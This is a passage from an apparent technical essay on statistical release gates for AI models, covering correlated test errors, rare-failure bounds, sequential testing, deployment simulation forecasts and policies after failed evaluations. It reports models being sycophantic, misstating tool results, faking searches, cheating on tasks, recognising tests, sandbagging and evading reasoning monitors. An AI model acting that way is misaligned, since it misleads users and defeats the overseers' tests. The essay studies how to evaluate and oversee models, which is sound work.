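| 5 | 47.2 | 0.02 | 0.04% | 46.3 |

After one pass, the share of bad models is 6.5%, which is above the limit of 1.96%. Requiring two passes lowers the share to 1.9% but rejects 19% of the acceptable models. This gate is barely better than releasing nothing. The net benefit peaks at four passes, where the developer rejects about a third of its acceptable models. A fifth test would reject another five acceptable models to prevent 0.06 bad releases, which is not worthwhile even if one bad release counts as much as 50 rejected acceptable models. A candidate that meets the limit is therefore fit to release, but another test may still be worth running.

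### When tests miss the same flaws

Tests are independent if an unacceptable model that passes one is no more likely than any other unacceptable model to pass the next. Two tests that use similar prompts or the same grader probably aren't independent.

If a developer knows the tests' miss rates but not how their errors overlap, it can only give a range for the combined miss rate. The bounds in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, put the chance that two tests with 25% miss rates both miss a flaw between 0% and 25%. In the example, up to five unacceptable models could pass both tests. If all five did, and the two tests raised their false alarms on different models, only 64 acceptable models would pass both, and 7.2% of releases would be unacceptable, slightly more than with one test.

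Pollanen examines how much correlation between tests weakens a gate in a less extreme model. His gate releases a candidate that passes at least r of k tests. Each candidate has a hidden trait θ, drawn from a normal distribution. For an unacceptable candidate, θ measures how hard its flaw is to detect, and for an acceptable one, how easily the tests detect its competence. Its score on a given test is √ρ·θ + √(1 − ρ)·ε, where ε is random noise drawn separately for each test, and the candidate passes if the score is above a cut-off. Acceptable and unacceptable candidates have different cut-offs, set to give the chosen false-alarm and miss rates.

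The number ρ is the latent correlation. At 0, the hidden trait has no influence and the tests err independently. As ρ approaches 1, the tests all give the same answer. The correlation an analyst would see in pass and fail results is lower than ρ. With the cut-off at zero, for instance, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces a correlation of one third between passes.

Pollanen compares gates by precision and retention. Precision is the probability that a candidate that clears the gate is acceptable, and retention is the share of acceptable candidates that clear it. His main configuration has a miss rate of 30%, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one. The table shows how many tests a pass-all gate needs to reach 99% precision.

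| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

The numbers grow so fast because the bad candidates that survive the early tests are mostly those whose flaws are hard to detect. Later tests catch few of them but still reject good candidates. Pollanen proves that, within his model, a pass-all gate can reach any precision short of 100% with enough tests, but the share of good candidates it keeps falls towards zero.

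A team with many tests doesn't have to require a pass on all of them. With 20 independent tests in this configuration, requiring 15 passes gives 99% precision and keeps nearly every good candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. Pollanen therefore recommends the most lenient gate that meets the precision target. Correlation between tests removes most of this flexibility. At a correlation of 0.3, no gate with 20 or 40 tests reaches 99% precision, and with 80 tests only the gate that requires every pass does. The approach also assumes that all the tests are noisy measures of the same requirement. A rule such as "never leak personal data" needs its own check, because passing other tests can't make up for breaking it.

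He also considers a team with 500 checkpoints, of which about 10 are acceptable, and 12 tests with the same error rates as before. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, a gate that requires passing all 12 tests should have a precision of 0.937 and release 0.4 bad checkpoints on average. If the correlation is really 0.4, precision is 0.616 and the gate releases 4.3 bad checkpoints on average. Requiring only 11 of 12 passes would have lowered precision by about 0.15, less than half the drop caused by the higher correlation.

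A precision of 0.937 justifies release if the loss is at most 15 times the benefit. At 0.616, the loss can be at most 1.6 times the benefit. Whether the loss is 10 or 15 times the benefit therefore matters less to the decision than which precision is correct.

These results are calculations from a model, not measurements of real pipelines. Pollanen assumes that every test has the same error rates and that a single trait links all the tests, whereas real suites may contain several clusters of related tests.

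Measurements of automated graders suggest that correlated errors are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models that graded the same items. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. A standard formula puts the number of effectively independent judges at k/(1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Under the same formula, adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 2.6.

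*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families, or with different prompt styles or training seeds, did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so a team that picks the best available graders may also get graders that make the same mistakes. These studies measured grading errors on single items, so their correlations can't be used as ρ in Pollanen's model, but they are a good reason not to assume that ρ is zero when tests share a grader.

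### Certifying a gate from labelled models

A developer can avoid assumptions about correlation if it has enough candidates whose true status it knows. Pollanen describes a procedure:

1. Fix the tests, their pass marks and a shortlist of gates, such as 10 of 12, 11 of 12 and 12 of 12.
2. Run the tests on separate samples of acceptable and unacceptable candidates that resemble those the gate will face.
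3. For each gate, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the share of unacceptable candidates that clear it, and a lower bound M on the share of acceptable ones that do.
4. Calculate M/(M + ΩU), where Ω is again the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one. This is a lower bound on precision.
5. Choose the most lenient gate whose lower bound meets the target.

Checking several gates makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the procedure divides the permitted error across all the bounds. With J gates and 95% overall confidence, each bound may be wrong with probability at most 0.05/(2J).

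The amount of data needed can be prohibitive. In Pollanen's configuration, with 20 gates on the shortlist and a gate known to keep at least 30% of acceptable candidates, the developer would need to test about 221,000 unacceptable candidates and have none clear the gate. Far fewer are needed when unacceptable candidates are less common. In the 100-candidate example, with a single gate known to keep at least 75% of acceptable candidates, 60 unacceptable candidates with no false clearances would be enough to meet the 1.96% limit.

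Even 60 may be hard to find, since checkpoints from one training run resemble one another and don't automatically count as independent. A company that trains a few large models a year is unlikely to certify a gate for them this way. The procedure is more realistic for small models or frequently updated applications. If no gate on the shortlist meets the target, there may be too little data, so the result doesn't prove the gates are bad.

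### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A developer may want to know whether a model produces a certain harmful output less than once in 100,000 uses. A test of a few thousand prompts will probably produce no such output, whether or not the model meets that standard.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. According to *R-BED*, 29 trials without a failure are enough to put the rate below 1 in 10, 299 to put it below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to put it below 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A model that meets this limit and handles a million requests a day could still average up to ten failures a day.

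Drug safety researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a trial that finds no side effects doesn't show that the drug has none, and tells reviewers to check how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can also make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, because a small trial leaves a high upper bound however safe the drug is.

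A gate should apply its threshold to the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not to the observed rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set a limit of 20% for false admissions before any results were known. It recorded none in 20 cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9%, within the limit. The same result would have missed a limit of 10%. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted queries is under the provider's threshold of 1 in 20, but the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 9%.

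A single failure means certification takes many more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI policies that control simulated robots, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, connects the number of trials to the loss from a wrong release. She compares two hypotheses, a high harm rate and an acceptable rate half as large, and calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change the probability of each. If the high rate is 1 in 100 and a candidate has a 20% chance of being unacceptable before the test, 520 prompts without harm lower that chance to 1.8%. This is just within the limit for release when the loss from a wrong release is 50 times the benefit of a correct one. If the high rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result lowers the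 chance only to about 16%, and getting below the limit would take about 5,000 prompts. At a high rate of 1 in 100,000, it would take about 505,000.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks can support claims about common harms but not about very rare ones. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result lowers the odds that a model is unacceptable by less than half if the high rate is below about 1 in 72,000. She argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for evidence other than a larger benchmark. She does not claim that any particular category of harm is that rare, since nobody has good estimates.

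A test that better distinguishes acceptable models from unacceptable ones can be more informative than a larger test. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a test useful for a gate.

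All these bounds assume independent trials that resemble real use, and a model that behaves differently when tested would break that assumption.

### A zone for collecting more data

A single threshold forces a decision even when the evidence is weak. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains Pauker and Kassirer's later work, which splits the treatment threshold in two. The doctor rules out the disease if its probability is below the lower threshold and treats it if the probability is above the upper one. Between the two, another test is worth running.

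Suppose the developer in the example can run one more independent test at no cost. If it releases the candidate only on a pass, the expected value is 0.9(1 − p)B − 0.25pL. When L is 50 times B, testing is better than releasing at once if p is above 0.27%, and better than withholding if p is below 6.7%. A candidate that has passed one test has a p of 6.5%, which is just inside this range, so it should be tested again. One that has passed four has a p of 0.15% and should be released without another test. The range would be narrower if the test were costly, and its upper limit would be higher if the developer had the option of several more tests.

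Restricted release is another option in the middle zone. Suppose releasing a model only to vetted users yields 30% of the benefit but cuts the loss to 3B. Restricted release is then better than withholding if p is below 9.1%, and full release is better than restricted release only if p is below 1.5%. The candidate with two passes and a p of 1.9% would qualify for full release if the only alternative were withholding it, but with restricted access available, it should go to vetted users first.

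In the two-threshold scheme of Ali and colleagues, evaluators base decisions on the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. If the interval contains both thresholds, they should grade more items before deciding. They need about 196 items to distinguish thresholds 5 percentage points apart when the score is near 85%.

In the bank pilot, the Gemini system scored 80% against thresholds of 75% and 80%. With 196 items, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 86%, which contains both thresholds. Grading about 250 items would raise the lower end to 75%. But if the system's true rate is exactly 80%, grading more items will not reliably place it above the upper threshold.

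In simulations reported in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, the gate made more errors with 20 test cases than with 200. The gate compares a new version of a system with the old one and estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower. It promotes the new version if this probability is below 40%, blocks it at 80% or above, and otherwise sends it to a person. When the new version was 5 points worse, the gate still promoted it in 33% of runs with 20 cases and 22% with 200. When nothing had changed, the gate held back 49% of versions with 20 cases and 24% with 200. Raising the promotion cut-off from 40% to 50% increased the share of worse versions promoted to between 30% and 44%, depending on the number of cases.

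### Checking until something passes

Collecting more data makes an unacceptable model more likely to pass if the developer stops as soon as the result is good. If the model has a 25% chance of passing any one run, it has a 76% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs. The same applies to a series of unacceptable checkpoints if the developer releases the first one that passes.

Even small adjustments to the number of tests can raise the chance of certifying a system that fails too often. *CORE-RL* suggests enlarging the sample only while certification still looks feasible. For example, a team could run 45 trials and certify the system if none fails, or continue to 77 if exactly one does and certify it if no more fail. Either sample size alone, fixed in advance, would limit the chance of certifying a system with a true failure rate of 5% to the intended 10%. Combining them this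 way raises that chance to 14.5%. Pollanen likewise warns that his own bounds do not remain valid if a team recalculates them as data arrive.

Sequential methods allow evaluators to check the results repeatedly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them through betting. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system is bad, at odds that give no expected gain if the claim is true. In that case, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, no matter how often anyone checks it, so reaching 10 is good evidence against the claim.

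To test the claim that a system fails at least 5% of the time, the evaluators could multiply the stake by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure. The stake reaches 10 after 56 successes in a row. If one trial fails, reaching 10 takes 96 trials in all. The plans with a fixed number of trials needed 45 and 77, so being able to stop at any time requires 11 extra trials here if none fail and 19 if one does.

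In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) run two such bets at once, for auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. One accumulates evidence that the system has a weak spot, meaning a sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below a set level. The other accumulates evidence that the auditor's search will not find one. Either can end the audit, sometimes after only 20 observations. But a pass certifies the system as a whole only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak spot that exists.

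Most of the direct evidence on sequential release rules concerns individual outputs. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies a coding system that writes up to ten programs for a task and must decide when to release one. The system has access to the results of 30 tests, and another 70 hidden tests determine whether the program is correct. The paper's rule compares each score with those of earlier high-scoring but wrong programs, and accumulates the evidence as a bet.

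On 30 tasks that the system never solved, a rule based on the model's confidence released a wrong program 77% of the time, and one that waited for a stable, high score did so 23% of the time. The betting rule, set to limit false releases to 10%, released none. It still released a program on 77% of the 148 tasks that the system could solve, but took about six attempts on average instead of two. With no false releases in 30 tasks, the upper bound on the false release rate is 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% limit. The guarantee holds only if new wrong programs score no better than the ones in the comparison set.

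A follow-up, *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), fixes the pass mark and the maximum number of attempts before deployment. Experts grade a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release, and the method approves a rule only if its error rate is demonstrably below the limit after allowing for the number of rules tried. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the system handled without an expert rose from 2.5% to 24% as experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, against a limit of 5%. A developer that tests successive checkpoints could likewise decide before training how many it will test and what each must score, but to get the same guarantee it would need labelled models instead of labelled answers.

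## Checking that the score predicts behaviour after release

Error rates and confidence bounds describe how a model performs on a test. A score used in a gate also needs predictive validity, meaning it predicts how the model behaves once people use it. A developer can check this after each release if it prepares beforehand.

Before release, the developer writes down a forecast, for example that 20 in every 100,000 answers will cite an invented source. It also commits to a grader (the model and instructions that decide whether an answer counts), which conversations the later sample will cover, and how it will score the forecast. After release, it applies the same grader to real conversations. If staff could still change the grader at that point, they could make almost any forecast look right, and even a change made in good faith could be mistaken for a change in the model.

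The developer then compares the forecast with the outcome, checking both direction and size. The direction is right if the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common than it was with the previous model. The error in size is measured as a ratio, so a forecast of 20 per 100,000 and an outcome of 30 differ by a factor of 1.5. That error is harmless if the limit is 50, but if the limit is 25, the gate has passed a model that breaches it. The developer can also compare the forecast with a naive one, such as the assumption that the new model will behave like the last. If the naive forecast is just as accurate, the developer didn't need the test to make its prediction.

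### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of this helps if nobody measures the behaviour that turns out to matter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the version it replaced. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how the update got through review.

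The update's results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The sycophancy became clear after two days of wider use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

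The A/B test was about as realistic as a test can be, since it used real users in real conversations, and its results may have correctly predicted that people would like the model. The mistake was to treat their approval as a sign that the model was good for them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating. If the model had learned to please raters, that would both make it a problem and raise its score on the test.

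OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The testers' doubts were the better guide in this case. Measuring how well such doubts predict trouble in general would also require counting the updates that felt off to testers but turned out fine.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

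OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Carroll describes, is an attempt to forecast ordinary use directly. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, strip out identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
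4. The researchers freeze a grader for each kind on the list. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of four OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) released between August 2025 and March 2026. It uses about 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers.

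For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and scoring rule with an outside repository and measured the outcome in the second and third weeks after release. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

They compared the simulation with a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, and with a set of "challenging prompts", real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI already uses those prompts for launch decisions. The comparison is therefore relevant to OpenAI's existing release gates.

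### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Challenging prompts exist for nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 cases across three changes of model. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while results from the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, including those without challenging prompts, the simulation's accuracy on direction was 84%.

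Thirteen cases is a small sample. The two methods differed in five of them, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five involved extremist content, which no model had produced in response to the challenging prompts, so they could not be used to detect a change. The other two cases are stronger evidence. In one, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers.

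Before release, a developer also doesn't know which rates will change 1.5-fold. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. A developer could instead pay attention only when the simulation forecasts a large change. According to the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

Forecasts of size were more uneven. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

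| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
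| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. Its real rate was 21 times the simulation's forecast, and the naive forecast of 11.0 would have been much closer. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed GPT-5.4 based on the simulation's forecast, although the model's real rate was more than three times the limit.

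Forecast and observed rates correlate strongly across the three forecast releases (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The correlation is less useful for a gate than it sounds, because made-up facts are many times more common than extremist content in every model. A forecast that only ranked behaviours in their usual order of frequency would also correlate well with the observed rates.

On the registered test, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that a simulation with no real advantage would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. A few common behaviours dominate the average, and the simulation's loss on made-up facts cancelled its gain on tool results. The simulation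 also has a steady bias, which shows up mainly for behaviours whose rate changed little. When the forecasts are compared by the size of their errors, it beat the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

It did better than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

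A developer can allow for typical errors by leaving a margin. If forecasts are usually off by a factor of 1.5, it can require the forecast to be below two-thirds of the limit. Covering an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would require a forecast below one twenty-first of the limit, and few acceptable models would meet that requirement. Rare large errors also make alarms less reliable, because, as OpenAI points out, a steep rise in the forecast could be an artefact of the simulation.

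### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on real users' conversations with GPT-5.4. The conversations now matched, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates came from the simulated environment. They isolated the effect of the change in use by comparing this run with the original simulation, which had used conversations with GPT-5.2.

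The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee how people will use a new model. Carroll suspects that the main cause of these errors was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this difference, but only forecasts for later releases can confirm that the fix worked.

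The period from which traffic is sampled still matters. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

Agents are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on what a tool returns, and an untested model should not act on live systems. The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the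 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this help. This test measures how realistic the sessions looked, not whether forecasts from them are accurate.

### What the validation covers

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. A forecast that is accurate for the remaining traffic may not be accurate for a company that builds the model into its own product.

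The same OpenAI graders produced both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses half of all cases of some behaviour both before and after release, the two rates can agree while both are half the true figure. Agreement therefore shows only that the simulation predicts what the grader will later flag. For conduct such as deception, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would miss intentions that don't appear there. People outside OpenAI could check how much the graders miss by relabelling a random sample of answers from both periods.

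Another weakness is that the revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterwards they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The p-value against the naive forecast was 0.64 with the March forecasts and 0.20 with the April ones. The April value rose to 0.66 when the researchers corrected GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Every version is on record, so readers can see that the mistake had favoured the simulation.

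OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the only evidence is a single case. The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but the researchers ran the audit retrospectively, when they already knew about the behaviour.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the check with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time.

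### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens predictive validity because the model may then behave differently than it would in use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports an early measurement, in which researchers showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

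In the earlier example, 20 of 100 candidates are unacceptable, and a single test cuts the unacceptable share among those that pass to 6.5%. Suppose that 16 of the 20 unacceptable models detect the test and behave well while it lasts. Those 16 pass, along with an average of one of the other four (the test's miss rate is 25%) and 72 acceptable models. The unacceptable share is then 19.1%, almost the same as with no gate. Adding more tests of the same kind increases it further. If the gate requires four passes, the same 16 models get through but only about 52 acceptable ones do, which brings the share to 23.4%.

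Carroll measured how obvious OpenAI's tests were to GPT-5.2. When asked to label transcripts, the model classed 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In 27% of runs on one set of tests for scheming, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated for alignment, compared with 0.02% of real conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore avoids much of the problem, at least for GPT-5.2, though a later model may notice more. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that each generation is better at spotting tests, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even a simulation built on real conversations.

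Developers' latest system cards also report more evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, which is a problem for graders that depend on that reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports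 that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the US level within a few months.

cheema objects that the 43% comes with little or no estimate of how far awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to trust a passing score a little less or not at all.

Researchers can estimate the effect by changing what the model believes about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). A gate that allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs would have passed Fable 5.2 with that line and failed it without. peralice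 calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task chosen because it was likely to show a change.

Another method is to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions, according to system card passages reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

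Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for a planted one.

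Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the scores strongly in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, and the study covered only six models. But a gate based on this test would have raised false alarms, and a developer could not have corrected for the gap by adding a fixed number of points, because it varied so much between models.

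A model passes a test of dangerous capabilities by scoring low, so it could pass by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's view that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

A written gate therefore needs a rule for results that nobody trusts. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested, according to a system card passage that Willison quotes. Such a result should count as missing, and the gate's default for missing results should apply.

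Limited use under close monitoring can supply better evidence. According to a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI gave staff restricted access in 2026 to a model built to work alone for long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its release tests had missed. It paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests that the new tests predict real behaviour, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards at the same time, which could explain some of the improvement.

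### What an accurate forecast leaves open

The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results was nearly perfect. It put the rate at about three times GPT-5.2's, and the observed rate was about that high. But the researchers registered this version of the forecast when GPT-5.4 was already in use, so it did not protect the people who received the false results. With an earlier forecast, OpenAI could have delayed the model or retrained it. Whether users would have been better off depends on whether the retraining worked, whether it made something else worse, and which model they would have used in the meantime.

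OpenAI says it has since used findings from deployment simulation in decisions about safeguards and releases. This is evidence that the findings influenced those decisions, but not yet evidence that outcomes improved.

Acting on a forecast makes it harder to check. Suppose a developer expects 200 cases per 100,000 answers, patches the model, and observes 70 after release. Either the patch worked or the forecast was too high. The developer can run the patched model through the simulation before release and compare that second forecast with the outcome, but a match would not show how the unpatched model would have behaved with real users. If the developer withholds the model, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

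## Handling a failed evaluation: discarding, retesting or retraining

A developer whose model fails an evaluation can discard it and train another, retest it, or retrain it until it passes. All three approaches can produce a model that passes the same test at the same threshold, but in the example with 100 candidates, that model can be three times as likely to be unacceptable under one approach as under another.

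### One test, three policies

As before, the test has a miss rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In the first round, 77 models therefore pass, 5 of them unacceptable, and 23 fail, 15 of them unacceptable. The policies differ only in how they handle the 23 models that fail.

| After a failure, the developer | Unacceptable models released | Acceptable models released | Unacceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
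| discards the model and trains new ones until one passes | 6.5 | 93.5 | 6.5% |
| tests the same model up to three times and accepts any pass | 11.6 | 79.9 | 12.6% |
| retrains the model until it passes, but repairs nothing | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The first row assumes that each new run is an independent draw from the same pool, with the same 20% chance of being unacceptable. In every round, then, 5 in 77 of the models that pass are unacceptable. Since 77% of runs pass, filling 100 places takes about 130 runs.

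In the second row, an unacceptable model has a 57.8% chance (1 − 0.75³) of passing at least once in three tries, and an acceptable one has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³). These figures assume that the test's errors are independent between tries. If the test always gives the same model the same result, retesting leaves the share at 6.5%.

Overall, 12.6% of the models that pass are unacceptable, but the share rises with the number of tries. It is 6.5% among models that pass on the first try, 34% (3.75 of 10.95) among those that pass on the second, and 80% (2.8 of 3.5) among those that pass on the third. A reader who learns only that a model passed cannot tell which group it belongs to.

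Retesting can help if every candidate gets the same number of tests. For example, if the developer tests each candidate three times and requires two passes, 15.6% of the unacceptable models and 97.2% of the acceptable ones pass. Only 3.9% of the released models are then unacceptable, and the developer keeps more acceptable models than with a single test. Retesting does harm when the developer retests only the failures and stops at the first pass, because failing scores tend to rise on a second try even if nothing has changed (regression to the mean).

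The third row shows the useless patch again and assumes that retraining harms none of the acceptable models. To do as well as retesting, retraining would have to fix about half of the 15 unacceptable models that failed.

### Selecting models with a test and training them on it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a forum post by Matt MacDermott (2025), argues for discarding a model that fails a misalignment detector, which is a test for goals or habits that the model's developers did not intend.

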